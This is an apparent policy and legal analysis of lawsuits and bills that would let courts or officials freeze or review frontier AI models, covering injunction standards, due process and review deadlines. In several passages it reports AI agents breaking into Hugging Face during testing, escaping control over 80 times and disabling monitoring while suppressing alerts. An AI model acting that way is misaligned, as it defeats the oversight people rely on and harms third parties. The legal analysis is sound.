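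A 1% chance that AI kills everyone would expose each member to a risk 2,000 times as large as the cancer risk, yet a judge would be more likely to call it speculative. This is partly justified, because scientists could calculate the cancer risk from data. But the judges were also swayed by the fact that somebody would almost certainly get cancer, whereas the AI catastrophe would probably never happen. That difference depends on how the risk is spread among people rather than on how large it is for each of them.

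California courts don't have to follow the federal rule. To sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice she challenges. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to a health insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that this time could count as lost money or property, so long as the association had not spent it preparing its lawsuit.

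The four nonprofits seem to have written their complaint with this case in mind. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that they claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. They have a decent chance of establishing standing, but the companies may reply that the nonprofits campaign about AI and were only doing their normal work.

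State officials avoid most of this problem. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in June, says in his complaint that the law authorises his office to sue in the public interest. In September he asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Claims Journal, that motion was still pending in mid-November.

### Why a small chance of disaster is rarely enough

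A trial may take years, and the companies release new models every few months, so the nonprofits will probably need a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the trial is over. To get one in federal court, they must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order is in the public interest.

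The Supreme Court set out this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The NRDC wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar off southern California because the noise might injure whales and dolphins. The Navy said it had trained there for 40 years without a documented injury. The Ninth Circuit had held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough if the plaintiff had a strong case. The Supreme Court called this too lenient and said the harm had to be likely. It also found that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the animals, even if that harm was certain.

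The test handles rare disasters poorly because it requires harm to be "likely." Suppose one plaintiff shows a 60% chance that a builder will cut down a historic oak before trial, and another shows a 1% chance that a chemical plant will explode and kill 10,000 people. Only the first plaintiff meets the requirement, even though the expected death toll in the second case is 100 people.

The rule is justified because a preliminary injunction restrains someone whom no court has yet found to have broken the law. If a possible harm were enough to get one, a plaintiff could stop almost any business, which is the problem with full precaution.

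California's rule is more flexible. A state judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and compares the harm each side would probably suffer before trial. The stronger the plaintiff's case is on one point, the weaker it can be on the other. But the judge can't issue the injunction, however serious the harm, unless there is some possibility that the plaintiff will win.

Even under California's rule, only harm before the trial counts, which shrinks the nonprofits' best-known number. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 25%. He gave no period, but if the risk is spread evenly over 20 years and the trial is two years away, only 2.5 percentage points fall before the trial. If developers outside the lawsuit account for half of that risk, the order could prevent at most 1.25 points. A 1.25% chance of human extinction is still an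 enormous expected loss, but the harm is far from likely.

A few judges have been willing to require a lower probability of harm when the harm would be more severe. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), an Illinois village sued, before any waste had escaped, to close a hazardous-waste landfill above an abandoned coal mine. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and remove the waste because it thought serious harm was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but wrote that a severe harm should justify an injunction at a lower probability. His approach is close to the break-even rule, and a California judge could adopt it but wouldn't have to.

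To get a preliminary injunction in California, the nonprofits would normally also have to guarantee compensation for the defendants' losses if the order turns out to be wrong. In the hospital example, keeping one model off the market cost $100 million a year. Freezing the best models of five large developers would cost far more, and no nonprofit could easily guarantee that amount.

Lawsuits about things that have already happened fit the usual tests much better. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and also for unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* quotes Bonta as saying that the attack was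 "predictable" and had nothing to do with "science fiction fantasies". He can ask a judge to infer that something that has happened many times will happen again, so he doesn't need to predict an unprecedented disaster. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

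### The end of the world in a Hawaii court

The closest precedent for the nonprofits' suit is a case about the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's proton collider near Geneva. In March 2008, before it started running, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in federal court in Hawaii. They said its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. CERN's physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and other astronomical bodies with even more energy for billions of years without destroying them.

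Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that September without deciding who was right. The plaintiffs had relied on a law that requires an environmental study before any "major federal action". Gillmor held that she had no jurisdiction because the American role in the collider was not a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the collider's cost, and did not control it. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit added that Wagner's "speculative fear of future harm" did not give him standing, and that the American government's failure to produce an environmental report would not cause the destruction of the Earth.

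Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint the same year. The judges said that the size of the feared loss, even the destruction of the Earth, did not excuse the complainant from explaining coherently how it could happen. This is a sensible minimum. The AI plaintiffs meet it for cyberattacks, since they can describe attacks that have occurred, but they will find it harder to meet for human extinction.

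An American judge also can't dispose of the AI case as Gillmor did, because the defendants build the models themselves and most of them are based in California. The AI companies have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument, because frontier models have no natural counterpart that has existed for billions of years.

### Judging the experts instead of the science

Eric Johnson, a law professor, thought the courts should have taken up the collider question. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he accepts that a judge can't check the physics. Expert witnesses don't solve this, because nearly everyone who understands the subject belongs to a profession that wanted the collider to run. He proposes that the judge examine things she can understand, such as what the experts stand to gain, whether their organisation's culture allows dissent, and how well their methods have worked.

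For example, physicists first argued that colliders could not make black holes. After new theories suggested that they might, physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate at once, and later that dense stars had survived the same kind of collisions. The last argument may be sound, but a judge can see without knowing physics that the earlier ones had to be replaced, and that most of the people who wrote CERN's 2008 safety report worked for CERN.

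The AI developers have a financial incentive to say their models are safe. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic was preparing in November to sell up to $64.35 billion of shares to the public, and a freeze would make those shares much less attractive. A judge should therefore give less weight to the companies' assurances of safety.

The developers' culture is harder to assess. Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. But he also relies on OpenAI's own reports, including one from October that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring and suppressed its alerts. Publishing this makes OpenAI more open than a company that hides it, but OpenAI still has a serious problem. On methods, outsiders can repeat many of the developers' capability tests, but the Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI could not reliably contain its agents.

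The critics have incentives too. Advocacy groups can raise money and get attention by warning of disaster, and an organisation founded to oppose dangerous AI is unlikely to reward a member who decides the danger is small. Employees who resign are more convincing, because they give up well-paid jobs. But the most frightened employees are the most likely to leave, so their warnings don't show what a typical colleague thinks. The critics' methods for forecasting extinction are also weak. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentions an Anthropic employee who put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at 10%, an estimate nobody can repeat the way AISI could repeat a hacking test.

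Johnson's proposal therefore gives a judge grounds to distrust both sides, but no estimate of how likely the harm is. If she ignores everyone with something to gain, she may have hardly any evidence left. His questions are more useful for choosing a remedy. A judge who distrusts a company's safety tests can order it to let an outside expert check them, and she needs much less confidence about the future to do that than to order a freeze.

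### What an executive's warning is worth

The nonprofits argue that the companies have already admitted the danger. California's rules of evidence generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it, including statements by people authorised to speak for it. Amodei's warnings are therefore probably admissible against Anthropic, but this rule doesn't make them admissible against Google. An admissible statement can still be weak evidence, and the quotations in this case vary widely in strength.

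| Statement | What kind of statement it is | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Altman in 2015: AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | A quip about the distant future | Almost nothing |
| Amodei in 2025: a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | A forecast with no date or defined event | That he takes the danger seriously |
| Anthropic in a November 2026 securities filing: insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe | A legal disclosure | How large a loss could be, but not how likely |
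| OpenAI in July 2026: its agents broke into Hugging Face | An admission of fact | That the attack happened and could happen again |

Altman's remark has little value except as publicity. He made it months before OpenAI existed, so he was not speaking for the company, and he went on to say that there would be great companies in the meantime.

Amodei's estimate deserves more attention because he sees internal test results that the public doesn't. But it is still an opinion about the future of AI in general, and he can believe without contradiction that the risk is 25% and that Anthropic's work reduces it. The estimate also isn't clearly against his interest, since a warning that a product could change the world can attract investors. Similarly, listing every conceivable risk in a securities filing helps protect a company against shareholder lawsuits.

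The companies' admissions about the present are much better evidence than their forecasts. Several have acknowledged that they don't fully understand how their models work. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) points out that not fully understanding a model isn't the same as being unable to control it, since people use many medicines and aircraft whose behaviour nobody can predict with complete certainty. He finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the nonprofits will have much more trouble justifying the freeze.

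An executive's warning would matter more after a disaster than before one, because the company could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the kind of harm it had described. If courts treated warnings as admissions before any harm occurred, they would mostly teach executives to stop giving them.

### Judges or legislators

People who want courts to step in can point out that nobody else is exercising binding control, since Congress has not agreed on rules and the September accord is voluntary. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit that the plaintiff filed after his proposals for state legislation in Hawaii died early. Unlike a legislature, which can ignore a problem for years, a judge has to rule on a case that is properly before her. She can also order companies to hand over documents and make executives answer questions under oath, which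 neither the accord nor the June executive order does. California's law expressly lets her forbid a practice that a company only proposes to engage in.

But a judge has only the parties to the case before her, so the nonprofits' freeze would bind five developers and leave their competitors, including those in China, free to catch up. She would also have to decide whether a model that is better at biology but worse at hacking counts as "more capable". If the models' outputs or weights are speech, her order could be a prior restraint.

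Different courts may also place conflicting demands on the companies. Another lawsuit, reported by CBS News and relayed by Bot Mutiny, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A company could lose one case for going too fast and the other for agreeing to slow down. Courts also have no accepted way to measure whether a model is aligned with human values, yet Claims Journal reports that eight states have asked courts across the country to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that alignment.

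California precedent also limits what a judge can do. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), the state's Supreme Court said that judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to prohibit conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. California's disclosure law for frontier AI neither bans more capable models nor clearly permits them, so the nonprofits' claim may survive this rule. But a judge could reasonably hesitate to impose a freeze that legislators did not choose when they regulated the same companies.

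Legislators are better placed than judges to decide whether an entire industry should stop. They must weigh safety against new medicines, jobs and competition with China, and voters can remove legislators who get it wrong. According to ABC News, the Democrats who won control of Congress in November have stressed the need to regulate AI. Legislators' failure to act so far may reflect lobbying more than considered judgment, but a judge would still lack the information to make the choice for them.

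A judge can still act on narrower and better-supported forecasts. For example, she could forbid OpenAI from running hacking tests on any system that can reach the internet until an outside expert confirms that the system is isolated. If the reports of more than 80 losses of control are accurate, another escape is likely without better safeguards, so a plaintiff might meet even the federal test. The order would burden OpenAI far less than a freeze would, and the expert could check whether the company obeyed it.

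## Notice, deadlines, reasons and appeal

Many bad decisions about uncertain harms come from ordinary mistakes, such as skipping an easy test or leaving an order in force after the danger has passed. Good procedure can prevent those mistakes before anyone has to go to court, although it can't establish whether criminals will attack a hospital next year. In her complaints about the GPT-5.6 preview, Michelle De Mooy essentially asks officials what their criteria are, how long they may take, and what law lets them act. A review law should specify all three before any developer submits a model.

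### The mistakes procedure can prevent

If officials don't publish in advance which models they will review, they can pick a company first and find a reason afterwards. Forecasts make this easy, because someone can describe a frightening use for any capable model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on emergency orders, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would require Energy Department testing before release, uses the same threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model exceeds the threshold. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold by regulation but not lower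 it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power than the threshold, the law would not cover them until Congress changed it.

A law can also make government action depend on an incident rather than a forecast. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies would report incidents to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days, and the department could then order them to slow down or shut off a system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes systems that a company doesn't offer to others and incidents that occur during structured testing. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in such a test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it, although Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

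Notice lets the developer correct officials' mistakes before the officials act on them. A developer usually knows things about its model that officials don't, for example that a jailbreak they have just heard about stopped working last week. Notice has to include the evidence to be useful, because the developer can't correct a mistake if officials telephone and mention only a threat to national security.

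Written reasons make it harder for officials to hide a guess or change their story later. Officials should set out each step of the forecast and state what finding would change the decision. An official restricting the hospital model might write that she estimates a 10% to 30% chance of an attack beating the hospital's defences, based on last year's attacks, and that she would lift the restriction if three other models on sale gave the same help. The developer then knows which test to run. Six months later, outsiders can compare her estimate with what has happened to similar hospitals, even if this model was never released.

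Without a fixed deadline, a review can block a release indefinitely even though no one has decided to ban it. The June executive order sets a 30-day period for government access but doesn't say what happens if officials aren't satisfied. A default outcome would settle in advance whether the developer may release the model when the time runs out.

At a hearing, the developer can expose errors of fact by questioning the evidence and presenting its own. An appeal to someone who did not make the original decision helps find flaws in the forecast, which people rarely notice once they have acted on it.

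A fixed expiry date matters more for an order refusing release than for most regulation, because a refusal tends to look like a success and officials otherwise have little reason to revisit it. By the time the order expires, other models may have caught up, so officials should repeat the comparison with models on sale before renewing it.

### How much process the Constitution requires

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's liberty or property without "due process of law", and companies are protected too. The leading case on how much process is due is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). In 1972, officials decided that George Eldridge, who received disability benefits, was no longer disabled. They let him reply in writing, but he could get a hearing only after the payments stopped, and that process often took more than a year. The dissenters noted that his family had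 lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed, but the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to two.

The majority weighed three things: how much the person stands to lose; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it; and how much the safeguard would burden the government and the public. The justices thought mistakes were fairly unlikely in Eldridge's case, because doctors' reports usually settle whether someone is disabled, and a hearing would add little to them. He would also get the missed payments if he won later.

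An AI developer would have a stronger case on some of these points, because no one will repay its lost sales and a forecast about foreign spies is much more likely to be wrong than a doctor's report about a bad back. But under *Mathews*, a court also considers whether the extra safeguard would help. Cross-examining an official about what attackers will do next year won't make her prediction much better, but letting the developer show that the jailbreak reveals only what other models already offer could change the decision. A short hearing on the parts of the forecast that can be tested is therefore far more useful than a long one on the whole forecast.

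The developer's claim to a hearing is stronger if its model is already on sale, as Fable 5 was. Courts protect an existing licence or business more readily than one that someone hopes to get, so a company waiting to launch a new model may have no constitutional right to a hearing, in which case Congress would have to provide one.

The government can often act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy poultry that the city considered rotten without first hearing the owner, because he could sue later and the public might eat the meat in the meantime. The later hearing must come soon enough to be useful. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing but ruled for him because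 he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. Anthropic was in much the same position in June, when it had several telephone calls with officials beforehand but no formal hearing during the 18 days.

The Court tolerated more delay in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), which concerned a bank president whom regulators had suspended after a grand jury charged him with a crime. It unanimously accepted that he might wait 90 days for a decision after asking for a hearing, partly because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause. An outside tester could play a similar part in an AI case. A court can more comfortably let the developer wait if CAISI or AISI has confirmed the dangerous capability than if the order is based on one company's report about another company's product.

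The break-even rule can help officials decide whether to hold the hearing before or after the order. Suppose a hearing on the hospital model takes ten days. If attacks are equally likely throughout the year, leaving the model on sale for those ten days means an expected loss of about $1.8 million, while removing it would cost about $2.7 million, so officials should hear the developer first. Now suppose someone has just published a working jailbreak, and a quarter of the year's risk falls in the next ten days, before the developer can repair it. The expected loss is then about $17 million, so officials should issue the order at once and hold the hearing while the order is in force.

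### The 30-day rule for drug trials

American drug law has a review deadline that has worked for decades. Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives these unless the agency orders a "clinical hold".

The FDA can impose a hold on a first trial if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk. The second ground prevents the company from benefiting from the deadline by submitting too little evidence. Unless patients are in immediate danger, officials are supposed to try to resolve the problem with the company first. They can order a hold by telephone, but they must explain it briefly at the time and in full within 30 days.

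Once the FDA puts a trial on hold, the default switches from permission to refusal. The FDA is supposed to answer within 30 days of receiving the company's complete response to the hold, but the company can't start the trial until the agency agrees. Refusal is also the default for selling the drug, which stays off the market if the FDA misses its target date for deciding on a finished application.

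This arrangement makes sense because a first trial usually involves a few dozen people who have agreed to take part, and doctors can stop it if something goes wrong. A mistake about a drug on general sale could injure thousands. An AI law could let a developer begin a limited hosted preview if the government does not object within 30 days, but require it to wait for a decision before publishing the weights. The comparison has limits, because a trial volunteer accepts the risk, while a preview customer may endanger a hospital that never agreed to it.

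Companies and officials have adapted to a similar deadline in merger review. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If the agencies need longer, they can demand many more documents, which often adds months. To avoid this, companies sometimes withdraw their notice and file it again, giving officials another 30 days. AI developers would probably also withdraw and refile if officials hinted that the alternative was a hold. The official statistics would then show few holds and quick reviews, even though developers waited much longer than the law appeared to allow.

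### The bills before Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither majority is close to the two thirds needed to override a veto, and the Associated Press reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. The current bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In September, Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a possible December floor vote on a combined package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

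The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model at any time, including its internal use by the developer, but there would be no general waiting period before release. The largest developers would have to hire outside verifiers, who would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours of finding it.

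The secretary could start with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for this, he must explain why in writing. The order must state the evidence behind it and what would end it, and Congress must receive a copy within three days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, he bears the burden of proof and must share all the information he relied on.

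A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the secretary has to issue a final order before then, with a full written finding, and he can't do this while a hearing request is undecided. If he misses the deadline, the restriction ends, and he can't issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different. This is a good default because the official who controls the timetable bears the consequences of missing it.

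A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office says he could renew it "only on a fresh finding", but that finding doesn't have to involve new evidence. He must consider the facts at the time of renewal, and these may be the same as before if nobody has run another test. Congress could require him to repeat the main tests before each renewal, or explain why he can't.

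The bill has other weak points. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if he has published methods for making one, which gives him a reason not to publish any. He may also choose the hearing officer, so during the first few weeks the developer can appeal the secretary's order only to someone who works for him. No court can intervene before a final order, except on some constitutional claims. After that, the federal district court in Washington, D.C., has sole jurisdiction and must set a schedule within 10 days of the developer's filing. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Export controls are not subject to this ordinary form of review.

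Most of these rules would have helped Anthropic in June. It would have received a written basis for the order and a list of conditions for ending it. It could have asked the secretary to lift the order and received an answer within 14 days. But the 18-day order would probably have ended before a hearing decision was due, and no judge would have reviewed it. To satisfy the concern in *Barchi*, Congress could require a hearing decision within about 10 days if the order took effect without notice.

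Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could also restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure. Any other action with that purpose or effect would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. A cabinet secretary's warning call to a chief executive might count as such an action. But the rule depends on the officials' grounds, so if they said they were worried about foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, they could argue that it didn't apply.

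Trahan announced a revised version on 19 November without Obernolte, who had led the original with her. It would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July bill would have blocked states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. As of 26 November she had published only a summary, according to Broadband Breakfast. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the revised bill the least prescriptive of three serious proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards, although it too would let the government block dangerous models.

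Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Schiff had praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), and his bill relies on independent verification organisations.

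The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, partly because CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve. They mainly criticize it because most of its rules would take effect only after 18 months, though the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

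The American AI Security Act would instead give the government 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and would let the developer release the model if officials missed the deadline.

Anthropic has been promoting its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying Politico, says the draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. This resembles the *Freedman* rule for film censors. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule because the department took its products offline in June, but the rule would also protect its competitors. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who doubted the legality of the June order, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

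The table compares the main terms. A dash marks a detail missing from public summaries, which the bill itself may cover.

| Proposal | Trigger | Standard for blocking | Clock | If officials do nothing | Burden | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | A decision by the commerce secretary, for example after a verifier's warning | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | The model stays available, or the order lapses | Secretary | Hearing in the department, then a federal court in Washington |
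| American AI Security Act | Government review before release | — | 30 days plus 30 | The developer may release | — | — |
| MONITOR Act | Plan to release an advanced model | Lack of approval | — | No release without approval | Developer, in effect | — |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Plan to deploy a model, even internally | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger | — | — | — | — |
| Anthropic's draft | Request from the Commerce Department to a judge | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Evaluators report danger within 72 hours | The model stays available | Commerce Department, in effect | A judge makes the first decision |

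Other Democrats also want a check before release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Commerce Committee again in January, proposes independent audits before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Representative Pramila Jayapal would require federal approval for high-risk systems and make AI companies renew their charters every 10 years. Ten years is far too long for any decision based on a forecast about one model to stand, though it may suit a company charter.

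### A report on day 29

Suppose the developer of the hospital model plans to release it as a hosted service on day 30 of a government review. On day 29 an outside tester reports that the model designed and carried out a complete attack on a simulated hospital network, including its backups. The model did this once, in a long session, and nobody has reproduced it.

The report shouldn't be dismissed just because the result occurred only once. A model's answers vary, so a real ability may appear only occasionally. If the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, there is about a 35% chance that ten more attempts will all fail. By the rule of three, it takes about 30 straight failures to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 10%. Testers can run many attempts at once, so they could probably finish in a week or two. They should also check the original tester's records, since a mistake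 in setting up the simulation could explain the result.

Under the American AI Security Act, officials could use the second 30 days, giving them until day 60, which is enough time for the repeat tests. If they reproduced the attack, they would have evidence about the first link in the chain. If they couldn't, or if they did nothing, the developer could release the model. This seems a good result. But if the report had arrived on day 59, officials would have had only one day to act on it, and a tester who wanted attention or worked for a competitor could deliberately report that late. A fixed deadline therefore needs some way to deal with late evidence.

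The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act on a report whenever it arrived. He could issue a provisional order without a technical assessment, but he would have to conclude, at least provisionally, that the risk was imminent and catastrophic. One unreproduced result is weak support for that conclusion. He would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order, and the easiest fix would be to wait two weeks while testers repeated the attack.

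If the developer refused, the secretary served the order on day 30 and the developer requested a hearing immediately, a decision would be due by day 60. The order would lapse a week after the decision, by day 67 at the latest. If the developer waited until day 40 to request the hearing, the order could last until day 75. If the repeat tests failed on day 44, the developer could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer by day 58. But if the secretary decided the tests had confirmed the danger, he could follow the provisional order with a final 90-day order. Even without a renewal, the model could be off the market for 135 days, which would cost about $37 million in the hospital example. For at least the first part of that period, no judge could consider whether the secretary was right.

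The MONITOR Act's approval rule would make the day 29 report easier for officials to handle, because they could withhold approval while they investigated. But they might not investigate. An approval rule by itself doesn't require anyone to repeat the test, and an official who fears blame can leave the report unresolved indefinitely.

A better rule would allow one 14-day pause per release in response to a serious late report. The tester would have to hand over full records, a separate team would try to reproduce the result, and officials would have to decide by the end of the 14 days. They could extend the pause only if the separate team's tests supported the report.

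### Release or refusal when the time runs out

The best argument for letting a developer release its model when officials miss the deadline is that officials shouldn't be able to block a release by failing to decide. Without a decision, the developer has no stated reasons to contest, and a court can review only the delay. American law lets a company sue over unreasonable delay, but such cases are slow, and the model would probably be out of date by the time a judge ruled. A release default also makes officials prioritize the tests most likely to change their decision, because they can't examine everything before the deadline.

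Defenders of a refusal default reply that a missed deadline is not evidence about the model's safety. The reviewer may have been short of staff, or two companies may have submitted models in the same week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a pre-release gate restrains developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. Under a release default, Congress could weaken the system by cutting CAISI's small budget, without repealing the law. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Thirty days might be enough time for a review in 2027 but not in 2029.

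Developers could also exploit a release default by supplying documents late or sending more than officials can review. The law can prevent most of this by starting the review period only when the file is complete and pausing it while the developer owes an answer. But officials can abuse that rule by asking for another document just before the deadline. A neutral person, such as a hearing officer from another agency, should rule within a few days on any dispute about whether the file is complete.

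A refusal default gives developers the opposite incentive. They will cooperate fully, because they get nothing until officials are satisfied. To get an answer, they will also agree to conditions that officials could not justify in writing. A rich company can bear the delay more easily than a small one whose money will run out if the review takes a year.

Another problem with a release default is that an official who hasn't finished her review by day 30 may block the model because people will blame her if she lets the deadline pass and an attack follows. The developer then gets a formal refusal when it might otherwise have had a slightly late approval. But the refusal comes with reasons and a right of appeal, so it is still easier to correct than a failure to decide.

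What happens when officials miss the deadline should depend mostly on whether anyone can undo the release. In the hospital example, monitored hosted access was clearly worth its risk, so the developer should be free to begin if officials haven't responded within 30 days. Publishing the weights was not clearly worth its risk, and nobody can recall them if a test on day 35 reveals something alarming. Silence should therefore count as refusal, with a second deadline after which a court must order officials to decide. Without the second deadline, officials could ban open models by never responding.

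This arrangement is harsh on developers who publish weights, including universities and small companies. Congress could soften it by applying the refusal default only to models that score above a published threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities, which would exempt most open models.

### Whether any reviewer will stay honest

Critics at the Cato Institute object that any vetting regime will be politicised or captured by the companies it regulates, however carefully Congress writes the procedure. Large AI developers have most of the expertise, so officials will ask them what the tests should be and hire their staff to run them. Existing companies may then support tests that they can pass easily and that newer rivals can't afford. Politicians can also use vetting to reward companies that please them.

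The bills provide some evidence for this worry. In the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary, who licenses the verifiers. A verifier's warning can lead to an order from the secretary, who also chooses the officer to hear the appeal. A president who controls the secretary has influence at every stage until the case reaches a judge. According to CNA, Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who wants to keep a client would still have some reason to be lenient.

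The July version of the bill includes safeguards against capture. It would require verifiers to prove their independence from the industry and disclose their funding. The heaviest duties would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which would spare small rivals. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier developers, tests by government staff might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Government testing would reduce companies' influence but increase politicians' influence, so it would address only half of Cato's objection.

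The objection is weaker as an argument against having any review law. In June 2026 there was no licensing law, and officials still used the powers they had to decide which customers could have GPT-5.6 and to take Fable 5 off the market. Without a statute, the companies had almost no way to object. So Congress can't prevent political interference just by not passing a law. It would also have to remove or limit the powers officials already use, as the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity rule partly would.

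Cato's argument counts strongly against a general licence such as the MONITOR Act's. When every release needs approval, every new model gives officials a chance to favour or punish its developer. An emergency power gives them fewer chances, and each use is more visible. Some favouritism would remain under either system, because procedure can't stop an official from finding a respectable reason for a decision she made on other grounds.

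Outsiders could detect some unequal treatment by comparing cases. The July bill would require the secretary to report to Congress at least twice a year on every order and how it ended. If the law also required him to list the reviews that ended without an order, with their start dates, delays and test results, anyone could see whether a company that had criticised the president waited longer than a competitor whose model got the same scores.

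## Secret evidence and interested witnesses

Outsiders can compare how officials treated two companies only if they know which models were reviewed and what officials decided. In 2026 the US government disclosed very little about either. Secrecy also makes individual forecasts harder to judge. A tester can find out in a few days whether a jailbreak works, but if officials withhold the result, everyone else has to trust their account of it. The problem is milder when the evidence is public but comes from someone who benefits if officials believe it.

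### The framework and the lawsuit

The White House finished its review framework by the start of August. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials told a handful of technology companies on 4 August that they would not publish it. Outsiders know its contents only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says that developers would store a model under high security during the review and log everyone who used it, and that officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Open models are reportedly exempt. If so, the framework leaves out the only kind of release that nobody can undo, and the public can't read the reasons for the exemption.

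The companies at the meeting know the rules and can plan their launches around them. Semafor reports that some in the industry worry that other companies may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) concludes that the secrecy favors incumbents, and she seems right.

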